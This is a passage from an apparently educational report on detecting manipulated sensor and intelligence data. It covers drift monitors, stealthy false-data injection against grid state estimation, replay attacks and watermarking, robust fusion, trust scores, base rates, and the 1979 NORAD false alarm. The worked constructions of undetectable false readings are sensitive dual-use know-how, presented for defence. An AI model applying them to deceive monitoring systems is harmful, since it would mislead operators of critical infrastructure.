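*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a version in which similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If snow in the new pictures lowers the average similarity between batches to 0.4 and the other two averages stay at 0.6, the result rises to 0.4.

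Neither formula identifies who caused a change. Snow, a new camera, fresh camouflage and a flood of planted articles can all raise D or MMD. Newer monitors can detect more about the kind of change, but not the intent behind it. *What Changed?* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to the right answers, but snow and camouflage paint could both be changes in the inputs.

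A hostile change may not alter the overall statistics. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change what they do while keeping the statistical profile of genuine transactions. Similarly, an army might hide launchers under the covers of the lorries it usually sends down a road. The pictures would look the same as before, but the correct label would have changed, and only someone who checked under the covers would notice.

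A change that affects only a small share of a stream can also go unnoticed. If launchers appear in 1 percent of the pictures, an adversary who disguises every launcher can't move D by more than 0.01. *DriftGuard* (2026), which is about moderating abusive text, therefore monitors high-risk groups separately. It also notes that a detectable change doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

The choice of measure affects which changes a monitor can detect. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested streams in which every item looked normal but the mix had changed, as if the share of lorries had doubled. A statistic for detecting unusual items missed the change, but tests that compared whole distributions, including MMD, detected it. Adversaries can also attack the monitors themselves. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines this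 possibility for software that detects malware.

After a drift alarm, people should inspect a sample of the new data and compare it with readings from other sensors before anyone retrains the model on it.

### False readings that leave no residual

In a power grid, a control centre uses many meters to estimate conditions that it can't measure directly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that someone who knows how the readings fit together can falsify them without changing the residual. They started from the simplified, linear model of a grid:

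z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown state of the grid and e the measurement noise. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more precise meters. It then checks whether the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

Suppose the attacker chooses any false change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

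x̂_false = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel. The estimate moves by exactly c, but the residual is the same as before, so no threshold on the residual can detect the attack.

In a small invented grid, three meters measure A, B, and A minus B. A is truly 10 and B is truly 4. Each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but these readings happen to contain no noise. With three readings and two unknowns, the test has one degree of freedom, and its threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate is 6.63.

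| | A meter | B meter | A − B meter | Estimate of A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the A meter | 13 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 33.3 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the A and A − B meters | 13 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |

Falsifying one meter makes the readings contradict each other and sets off the alarm, but falsifying two by the same amount moves A from 10 to 13 and leaves three readings that agree perfectly.

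Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker can always find such an attack if they control more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. In this small grid the difference is one, so any two meters are enough. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise usually needed only 10 to put a chosen error into one value. How many false sensors a system can tolerate also depends on how it combines their readings.

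This attack is still difficult to carry out on a real grid. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever engineers take a line out for maintenance, and alter meters that are often in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also note that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

A satellite navigation spoofer has fewer of these problems, because the satellites' positions are public and he can imitate all their signals at once. If he does this perfectly, his false delays fit a false position in the same way that Hc fits a false state, so comparing the satellites' signals with one another won't expose the spoofing. Baweja's check worked because the receiver's true position was known and the spoofer made small errors.

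### Old readings from a real plant

Replayed readings are hard for a passive test to detect because they were once true. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on records from a sodium test loop with 143 data channels and on a simulated chemical plant. Blakely falsified parts of the records and set the false-positive rate at 0.1 percent, or about three false alarms a day at one reading every 30 seconds.

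This table gives the share of falsified readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use long-established statistical methods.

| Falsification | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor slowly moves off, with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Related sensors move together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
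| False oscillation in a flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detector's fall from 100 to 10 percent on a slowly moving sensor is a reason not to trust simulator results, though the two plants also differed in other ways. The classical methods did well when related sensors moved together. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings, because Blakely did not calculate those changes from an exact H or design them to evade a particular detector. The plant ran almost entirely in a steady state, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do relatively better in a plant that often starts up and shuts down. A drone that keeps changing course is more like a plant of that kind.

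One classical detector compared each reading mainly with those just before it. It did no better than chance at finding a constant offset, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between them unchanged. It also rated a sensor frozen at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always has some noise. Other detectors caught both problems easily, so a service should run detectors that measure different things.

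### A secret nudge

The operator can expose a replay by disturbing the system and checking that the sensor registers it. Control engineers call this dynamic watermarking.

Take a drone's camera on a motorised mount, with a sensor that reports the mount's angle. At each step the software adds a small random nudge to the motor's command and keeps the nudge secret. It then calculates

r = new angle − old angle − command − nudge

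This is a simple case of the residual in *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026). If the sensor is working properly, only noise remains. If an adversary replays yesterday's angles, they contain yesterday's nudges:

r = yesterday's nudge − today's nudge + noise

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and the nudges have one of 0.2, a replay raises the variance of r from 0.01 to 0.09. A threshold that flags 1 percent of genuine readings would flag about 39 percent of replayed ones, so the replay would soon be noticeable.

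Larger nudges make a replay easier to detect but also make the system harder to control. Here they would shake the camera and blur its pictures. *DynaMark* (2025) uses machine learning to adjust the size of the nudges during operation, and includes tests on a physical stepper motor.

The method is harder to apply to camera images. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) points out that the established tests usually require an explicit model of the system and a small number of measurements at a time. A camera supplies millions of pixels, and no simple equation describes how each should respond to a nudge.

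Watermarking also misses some falsifications. If a compromised sensor adds 5 degrees to every angle, its readings still respond to each nudge, so it passes the test after the initial jump. An adversary who can read the nudges can calculate the right response. The method can't test an archive of public posts, because they don't respond to anything the service does.

Radar and lidar can test for false echoes by varying the signal they transmit. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes radars that randomly vary the frequency, phase or modulation of each transmission and check for the same variation in the echo. This stops an adversary from preparing a false echo in advance. The method would be less effective against equipment that records each pulse and sends it back slightly late, because the copy contains the random variation too.

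Lidar has a similar weakness if it varies only the timing of its pulses, as some commercial models do. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) cites an attack that defeats such a pattern at high speed and long distance. The chip it proposes also uses pulse strength.

### Changing what the attacker has to match

The attack on the grid works only if the attacker knows the current H, so operators can defend against it by changing H. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes devices that alter the reactance of power lines, which affects how much power flows through them.

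Suppose the operator of the small grid changes a line so that the third meter reports twice the difference between A and B. If A and B stay at 10 and 4, its correct reading is 12. An attacker who doesn't know about the change still adds 3 to the first and third readings, which gives 13, 4 and 15. But if the first two readings are 13 and 4, the third should be 18. The score rises from 0 to 11.1, above the threshold of 6.63, and the control centre gets an alarm.

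An attacker who watches enough of these changes may learn the pattern and adapt. Extra switching also wears out the equipment, so operators may prefer to combine these changes with adjustments they already make to manage power flows.

A reconnaissance unit can vary how it observes an enemy airfield, even though it can't alter the airfield itself. It might send a drone at an unannounced time and from an unusual angle, or randomly choose which other sensor will check a detection. A side view would expose an aircraft painted on the tarmac, but probably not an inflatable one.

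## Combining sources when some of them may be false

A drone's reported position can pass every test that uses only the drone's own readings. If a ground radar puts the drone 12 km away from that position, someone has to decide which source is wrong. The number of sources needed to settle the conflict depends on how many an adversary might control and whether he can corrupt several at once.

### Two false readings out of five

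Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a ship that is 20 km away. Three work correctly and read 19.9, 20.0 and 20.2 km. An adversary controls the other two and makes them read 27.0 and 27.1 km. The average of the five is 22.8 km, but the median, the middle reading when they are sorted, is 20.2 km. If the adversary raises both false readings to 1,000 km, the average jumps to 412 km and the median stays at 20.2 km.

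If two of five readings are false, the median can't be higher than every correct reading, because the median and the two readings above it would then all have to be false, making three false readings. The same argument works for low readings. The adversary can still move the median anywhere between the lowest and highest correct readings, so its error can be as large as that of the least accurate correct sensor.

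In general, an operator needs 2*s* + 1 sensors to get the right value when *s* of them are false. The operator needs only *s* + 1 to notice that something is wrong, because a single correct sensor will disagree with the false ones, provided the difference is larger than ordinary noise.

| Sensors in total | Compromised | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Nothing, if the false readings match |
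| 3 | 2 | That there is a conflict, but the majority is wrong |
| 4 | 2 | That there is a conflict, with two against two |
| 5 | 2 | The right value |

The same count applies to labellers who vote on a picture. Noticing that sources disagree is often enough if there is time to send another drone.

### Sensors that measure different things

Real sensors seldom all measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the general rule for a system that changes over time. An operator can correct any *q* false sensors only if he could still calculate the system's state after removing any 2q of them. In symbols, every nonzero z must satisfy

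|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible states, A describes how the state changes at each step, C turns a state into sensor readings, and T is the number of steps. The left side is the number of sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at some step.

The number is 2q because an attacker who can falsify q sensors can make two states that differ on only 2q sensors look the same. If the first state is true, he can falsify half of those 2q sensors to match the second. If the second is true, he can falsify the other half to match the first. The operator receives the same readings either way, so no software can determine which state is real.

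Suppose three radars measure a ship's position and two other sensors measure only its speed. If the ship were 5 km from its true position but moving at the same speed, only the three radar readings would change. The operator can therefore correct one false sensor but not two, even with five in total, because correcting two would require more than four sensors whose readings change. If an adversary makes two radars agree on a false position, the speed sensors can't show which position is true.

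The small power grid in the previous section has even less protection. Its three meters measure two unknowns, and removing any two meters leaves too few measurements to calculate both. An operator can therefore tell that one meter is false but can't work out which.

Taking more readings helps up to a point. Two readings from a radar that measures only position also give speed. But Fawzi and colleagues proved that once there are as many time steps as unknowns, further readings don't increase the number of false sensors that an operator can correct, which is always less than half the total. They also proved that almost all systems reach this limit, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers would reach it. Engineers don't choose sensors at random, so a real system may not reach it. The ship's speed sensors, for example, don't respond to position at all, which is the kind of exception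 the proof doesn't cover.

The rule is also slow to check. The simplest method tests every possible group of sensors, which means about a billion groups for 30 sensors. The rule also assumes that the correct readings contain no noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

### Command posts that have to agree

So far all the readings have gone to one trusted computer. Some systems have no such computer, and their members have to reach the same decision by exchanging messages, which is called Byzantine agreement. If the messages are unsigned, it takes 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* compromised ones, so a system needs four members to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two.

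The higher number is necessary because a compromised member can tell different members different things. Suppose an adversary controls C, one of three command posts, A, B and C. C tells A that an attack has begun and tells B that nothing has happened. When A and B compare what they heard, B says that C reported no attack. A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B is misreporting what C sent. If C has to sign its messages, B can forward the signed one and expose the contradiction. Signatures therefore allow agreement with fewer members, provided messages arrive within a known time.

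A sensor network can face both problems. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes a sensor that starts with a false reading from one that breaks the rules for combining readings. In such a network, each sensor repeatedly adjusts its value towards its neighbours' values. A compromised sensor can insert a new false value at each adjustment, and the error spreads from neighbour to neighbour. A central map like Maven's avoids this, but everyone who uses it depends on the computer that combines the data.

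### One transmitter and five false positions

These rules count sensors, but an attacker may be able to corrupt several at once. Suppose five drones report the position of the same launcher, and all five use satellite navigation to work out their own positions. If one spoofer shifts those calculated positions 12 km east, the five reports of the launcher and their median also shift 12 km east. The reports still agree as closely as before.

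It is therefore better to count what the attacker has to corrupt before he controls a majority.

| Five sensors that share | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | Three separate sensors |
| Satellite navigation | One spoofer that covers them all |
| A software supplier, for three of the five | One malicious update |
| A relay that can alter unsigned data | One relay |

Suppose each sensor has a 10 percent chance of being under the adversary's control, independently of the others. The chance that he controls at least three of the five is about 0.9 percent. Now suppose all five use software from one supplier, and there is a 2 percent chance he has corrupted that software. The total risk rises to about 2.8 percent, most of it from the shared software. Adding two more sensors with the same software would barely reduce that part of the risk.

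A shared time source is easy to overlook. Sensors from different makers and on different platforms may all set their clocks by the same satellites, so one spoofer can disrupt the timing of several at once.

### Two reports, or the same report twice

The same problem affects written reports, where it is possible to calculate how much a second source is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a brigade has moved. The odds are 1 to 99. A report then arrives that is ten times as likely if the brigade has moved as if it hasn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by ten:

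1/99 × 10 = 10/99, or a probability of about 9 percent

A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by ten again:

10/99 × 10 = 100/99, or about 50 percent

But if the second report is a copy of the first, it would have arrived whether or not the brigade had moved, so it multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 9 percent.

Analysts often don't know whether one source copied another. Suppose each source, working alone, would report the move 80 percent of the time if it had happened and 8 percent of the time if it hadn't. The value of a second report then falls quickly as copying becomes more likely.

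| Chance that the second source copied | Second report multiplies the odds by | Probability that the brigade moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 9% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes much of the benefit. The port closure belongs near the bottom of this table, because an analyst and a language model had both read about it in the same article. The same mistake can occur in sensor networks. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes "rumors", which arise when the same data passes between nodes undetected and software counts it more than once.

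The possibility of deception also limits how far a single report can shift the odds. Suppose a source reports that a brigade has moved, and there is a 10 percent chance that an adversary controls the source and would send the report even if it were false. The report is then at least 10 percent likely when the brigade hasn't moved, so it can't multiply the odds of a move by more than ten. Extra detail doesn't raise that limit, because the adversary can supply it too.

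### A letter for the source and a number for the content

Intelligence services had a practical way to handle doubtful sources long before they had models. Admiral John Godfrey, who ran British naval intelligence early in the Second World War, reportedly devised the Admiralty scale, which NATO members still use. The scale gives each item a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content's credibility. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source with too little history to judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can evaluate.

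Analysts should judge each half separately, so that a trusted source doesn't make an unlikely claim look likely. Here is how they might rate some of the material that reaches a model:

| Item | Possible rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed frame from a reliable drone, with a position that radar contradicts | A5 | The source has a good record, but other evidence makes the position improbable |
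| Anonymous photograph of a launcher that a radar satellite also detected | F1 | Nobody knows the source, but an independent sensor confirmed the content |
| Summary from an untested chatbot, with no sources | F6 | There is no basis for judging either |

A valid signature helps analysts assign the letter for source reliability, because it ties a record to a source whose history they can look up, but it doesn't help them assign the number for the credibility of the information. Software that merges the two ratings into one confidence score loses this distinction, and might rate both the spoofed drone frame and the anonymous photograph "medium".

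The scale doesn't solve the copying problem. A report should get a 1 only if independent sources confirm it, but an analyst who mistakes five copies for five sources will give it a 1 anyway. An adversary can also earn a good letter for reliability by supplying accurate information for long enough.

### Heat from the motor and an echo from the missile

Missile warning has a stricter rule, called dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that rely on different physical effects should both detect an attack. In the American system, satellites detect the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, and ground radars then track the missile. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this arrangement "fundamental and critical" to the system's design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear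 forces, uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level when satellites detect a possible missile, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*.

The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up other events in the atmosphere and on the ground that resemble one. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about unusual readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Something that only looks like a burning rocket motor is unlikely to produce a radar track at the right place and time. A satellite detection and a matching radar track are therefore much closer to independent reports than detections from two similar satellites would be.

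This check takes time. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and the radars would pick it up several minutes after the satellites did. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner.

Two kinds of sensor can still be wrong at the same time, for example when both detect a heated, metal-coated decoy. But the decoy's makers have to imitate two physical effects instead of one, and both have to be in the right place.

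### The attack that appeared only on the display

On 9 November 1979, a display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, indicated a massive Soviet strike. The display was showing a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Odom (1979) passed on a detailed account by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, in the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*.

According to Brown, NORAD's staff couldn't immediately recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a real one. The same warning went automatically to other command posts, but some of those also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had found contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles, though both were working. Officials judged the attack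 false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts from a different moment.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, about a call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was told that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates heard this story from Brzezinski, and some details may be unreliable. For instance, Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, but the National Security Archive explains that the false warning came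 from software for testing NORAD's computers, and that nobody could reproduce the failure that moved its data to the live display.

This was an accident, but an intruder who inserted false data into NORAD's computers could have produced the same display. The sensors were all correct, so better sensors would not have helped. The direct connections helped because they bypassed the computers that held the false data. A display that accepted only records with a sensor's signature would have rejected the test scenario.

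Only some of the warning sensors fed all four major command posts directly. According to Hart and Goldwater's 1980 account, these were the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other posts. In an attack with land-based missiles, the satellites would therefore have been the other posts' only source independent of NORAD. Radar confirmation would have reached them through NORAD's computers, and a fault there could have corrupted it.

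In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's connections to other command posts put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers realised within minutes that the warnings were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had received different numbers. A competent attacker would have sent every post the same believable warning, leaving only the check against the sensors. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After June, it told him to first compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's under most conditions.

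Brown found the 1979 episode reassuring overall because people had caught the error in time. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued, according to the National Security Archive, that it could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense. A real test launch would have given the satellites something to detect, so their data would have contradicted the false warning less clearly, and an adversary could deliberately choose such a moment.

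The obvious repair was to keep test data away from the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the false alarm, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Comparing the two streams of data was still difficult. In 1985 GAO found that the computers at NORAD and at other commands still didn't process data identically, so a difference between two displays could also come from the software.

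### Weighting sensors by their record

A median gives every sensor the same weight, but software can give more weight to sensors that have agreed with the others in the past. Hallyburton and Pajic built such a system and tested it in a driving simulator, where four vehicles or fixed sensors watched the same road junction with lidar. In the attacks, an insider with valid cryptographic keys made one or more of the four report objects that weren't there, leave out real ones or move them. All these reports would have passed access controls and signature checks.

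The software predicts what each sensor should be able to see. This matters because a sensor behind a bus would otherwise lose trust for missing a pedestrian on the other side. It then keeps two running totals for each sensor, α for agreement and β for disagreement, and calculates

trust = α / (α + β)

A sensor with a trust score of 0.2 has much less influence on the combined map than one with a score of 0.9. The software rates each object on the map in a similar way and can flag a doubtful one for someone to investigate. It keeps the object because later evidence about it also affects the trust scores of the sensors that reported it.

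The attacks caused 94 percent less error in this system than in ordinary fusion, and the system identified compromised sensors with nearly 90 percent accuracy. However, both results come from a simulator, and the researchers tuned the system on simulated attacks of the same general types. The trust values settled in the experiments, but the researchers couldn't prove that they always do.

Agreement between sensors is useful evidence only if most of the trusted sensors are correct. If an adversary controls three of the four and makes them report the same false data, the software may flag the correct one as faulty. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving well-protected sensors a high starting trust, so that they can outweigh a larger number of unknown ones. This removes the need for a correct majority, but it requires assuming in advance which sensors are safe. If the adversary has compromised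 a protected sensor, the high starting trust gives its false reports more weight.

### An attacker who behaves well first

An adversary might let a compromised sensor report accurately until it has earned trust. Hallyburton and Pajic included a random wait before each attack in their large set of simulated attacks, so some compromised sensors already had a good record when they began to send false data. The overall results don't isolate the effect of that record. A direct test would compare attackers who wait ten seconds with attackers who wait ten minutes.

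The system can limit how much trust a sensor accumulates by weighting disagreement more heavily than agreement and by gradually discounting old evidence. A simplified version of the formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. In this version, α and β both start at 1, every correct report adds 1 to α, and the adversary then sends only false reports. The table shows the number of false reports before trust falls below 0.5.

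| Correct reports first | False reports count once | False reports count nine times | Nine times, and old evidence fades by 5% per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 200 | 201 | 23 | 3 |

With both features, an adversary who behaves well for ten times as long can send only one more false report, instead of about ten times as many.

An adversary can keep a compromised sensor trusted by sending false reports only occasionally. If each false report counts nine times as much as a correct one, a sensor that sends one false report in 20 settles at a trust of about 0.68, and its trust stays above 0.5 as long as fewer than one report in ten is false. A stricter penalty would catch the adversary sooner, but it would also lower trust in uncompromised sensors that make ordinary mistakes, because one that is wrong 5 percent of the time has the same score as the adversary's.

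Trust scores also fall only after a false report has arrived. An adversary who needs just one false report at the right moment, such as a report of a launch that never happened, may not care what happens to the sensor's score afterwards. Double agents work the same way, passing on accurate information for months so that an important lie will succeed. The two-sensor rule offers some protection because no single source can confirm a launch, however good its record.

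## The costs and limits of treating every input as hostile

A service that trusts no source by default will reject some true records along with the false ones. Because manipulated records are usually rare, a test can catch nearly all of them and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

Suppose a million records arrive each day and an adversary has manipulated 100 of them. A test detects 95 percent of the manipulated records and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Each day it raises

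0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Only 0.94 percent of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each one, checking them all takes 336 hours a day, which is full-time work for 42 people. Each analyst would check about 240 alarms per shift and find two manipulated records.

A more sensitive test would hardly help, because even perfect detection adds only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false ones would have to fall to 95 a day, which means a false-positive rate of

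95 / 999,900 ≈ 0.0095%

or about a hundredth of the original rate. People who judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He argued that the false-alarm rate limits how well such software works, and that the rate it needs may be unattainably low. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, gives a milder example. If 1 percent of connections are attacks and the software is 90 percent accurate, about 92 percent of its alarms are false. The slides add that people tend to disable or ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

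Sending every flagged record to a second test helps if the two tests make unrelated errors. If the second test had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. But two tests often flag the same genuine record, for example because it came from a new camera. If a fifth of the false alarms also failed the second test, 2,000 would remain.

The result also depends on where the records come from. In March 2026 Pole Star Global found suspicious positions for 231 of 3,396 vessels in the Gulf. If all 231 positions were false, the original test would raise about 219 true alarms and 32 false ones, so 87 percent of its alarms would be real. An operator therefore needs to estimate how common manipulation is in each place, but nobody has a good estimate for most places.

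### Accept, reject or check

Whether to reject a doubtful record depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the record is false, R the cost of rejecting a true record, and A the cost of accepting a false one. Accepting the record has an expected cost of p·A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·R. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > R / (R + A)

If rejecting a true record does 5 units of harm and accepting a false one does 100, the service should reject any record whose chance of being false is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. This threshold is strict enough to reject records that are probably true. But a flagged record from the million-a-day stream has only a 0.94 percent chance of being false, so the service should accept it. An alarm from this test would justify rejection only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.19 percent.

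Often there is another option, such as sending a drone to look or calling a shipping agent. If that check costs 1 and settles the matter, the choices compare like this:

| Chance that the record is false | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94% (alarm in the ordinary stream) | 0.94 | 4.95 | 1 | Accept |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Check |
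| 87% (alarm in the Gulf) | 87 | 0.65 | 1 | Reject |

With these costs, the service should check any record with a 1 to 80 percent chance of being false. If a check cost more than about 4.8, checking would never be worthwhile, and the service would go back to accepting or rejecting records without checking them.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar middle course in network security. Acting on every alarm costs too much, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so operators would wait for a calculated time before acting. Waiting is reasonable when the suspect is a user browsing files, but much less so when the record is a missile track.

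The costs are partly guesswork, and nobody can say exactly what it would have cost to board the Chinese ship. They also vary, since losing the only report from a town matters more than losing one of a thousand frames of the same road. Writing the costs down still helps, because an officer who rejects everything doubtful is implicitly setting A very high or R very low, and colleagues can challenge those values if they can see them.

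### Getting true records thrown away

An adversary who knows how a service handles doubt can make it discard the truth. Suppose a service can't tell genuine posts from fakes one at a time, so it judges all the posts from a region together. People there write 1,000 genuine posts a day, and an adversary adds x fakes. The fake share passes the threshold when

x / (1,000 + x) > R / (R + A), which gives x > 1,000·R/A

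If the service assigns a penalty of 5 to discarding a true post and 100 to accepting a false one, an attacker needs just over 50 fakes to make it discard 1,000 true posts. Raising the penalty for accepting a false post to 500 reduces that number to just over 10, so a more suspicious service is easier to attack this way. The attack fails if the service can recognise individual fakes, because it can then remove them and keep the rest.

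An adversary can also exhaust the reviewers. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024) considers "Dual Denial of Decision" attacks, which aim to overload both an AI system and the people who work with it. In the first example, an adversary who set off another 10,000 alarms a day would double the number of analysts the service needs, even if the records that triggered them contained nothing false.

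Soviet intelligence tried a different version of this in 1962, when Moscow was secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. According to Clark (2021), it passed accurate details of the missiles through Cuban exile groups in the United States, knowing that American analysts did not consider those groups credible. The analysts dismissed the reports. Clark's source is Hansen's *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), so the two are a single account of what Soviet officers intended.

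The analysts had good reason to doubt such reports. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, US intelligence had received more than 200 human-source reports of missiles or atomic weapons in Cuba before January 1962, months before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, conceived of the deployment. Given that record, a new report from a similar source was unlikely to be true.

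Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, later defended his analysts by arguing that aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense* also gives the critics' reply, that the analysts asked the right question but dismissed the right answer because they had little evidence to confirm it.

The record of false reports justified doubting each new one, but it didn't justify dropping the question, because missing real missiles would have been extremely dangerous and a spy plane could check. Checking was also risky. Washington had restricted flights over Cuba in September for fear of losing an aircraft, and a U-2 didn't photograph the missile sites until 14 October.

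### Small processors, short messages and old radars

A service could avoid some of this guesswork if every record came with a valid signature. Signing records is practical for a modern camera but much harder for many of the devices and partners that supply intelligence data.

Computing time is a modest problem. On the Cortex-M4, a processor common in small devices, optimised software takes roughly half a million clock cycles to make an Ed25519 signature, a widely used type, and a little over a million to check one. At 100 million cycles a second, signing takes about 5 milliseconds and checking about 13. ML-DSA, a newer type designed to resist quantum computers, takes around 4 million cycles to sign, or 40 milliseconds. A camera recording 25 frames a second has 40 milliseconds per frame, so signing every frame with ML-DSA would take all the processor's time. The camera's designers could add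 a faster chip or sign once for every second of video.

Bandwidth matters more for short messages. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, and the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes.

| | Unsigned | With Ed25519 | With ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed drone frame | 200,000 bytes | 0.03% larger | 1.2% larger |
| Ship's AIS position report | 21 bytes | 4 times as large | 116 times as large |

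Ships share AIS radio channels that carry 9,600 bits a second, so one ML-DSA signature would occupy a channel for two seconds. A ship could sign a batch of reports together, but nearby ships couldn't check a position until the batch was complete, and that delay makes batching poorly suited to avoiding collisions.

Replacing keys in the field is slow. A technician who can visit four remote sensors a day needs 500 working days to replace the keys on 2,000 of them. Sending new keys by radio is much faster, but each sensor has to verify that its new key is genuine. If it uses the old key to do this, a thief who has the old key can also send a new one. Each sensor therefore needs a separate recovery key in protected hardware, which someone has to install before the old key is stolen.

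It is hard to decide how long certificates should last for units that may lose contact. If a sensor's certificate expires after a day, a unit whose link has been down for three days has to reject its own working sensors or accept expired certificates against the rules. If certificates last 90 days, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for most of that time at any post that hasn't received the list of revoked certificates. An adversary who can jam the link can also choose when short-lived certificates run out, by blocking their renewal. A service might let a cut-off unit keep using expired certificates for local decisions but mark the records so that headquarters can check them once the link returns.

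An old radar may stay in service for decades. Even if a gateway signs its output, the cable between them remains unprotected.

Data from allies may arrive unsigned for good reasons. A complete provenance record shows which aircraft took a picture, when and from where, which could expose a secret source or a flight that the ally doesn't want to acknowledge, so the ally may remove the record before sharing the picture. Commercial resellers may do the same to hide their suppliers from competitors. If the receiving service rejected all unsigned data, it could lose an ally's pictures of a rare launcher, for example, and it may have no other way to get them.

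### Something has to come first

Checking a signature only moves the trust to something else. An archive has to check a camera's certificate with the key of the authority that issued it. Checking that key the same way would require another key, so an engineer has to install the authority's key by hand and trust the people who delivered it. The engineer also has to trust the makers of the processor that runs the checking program.

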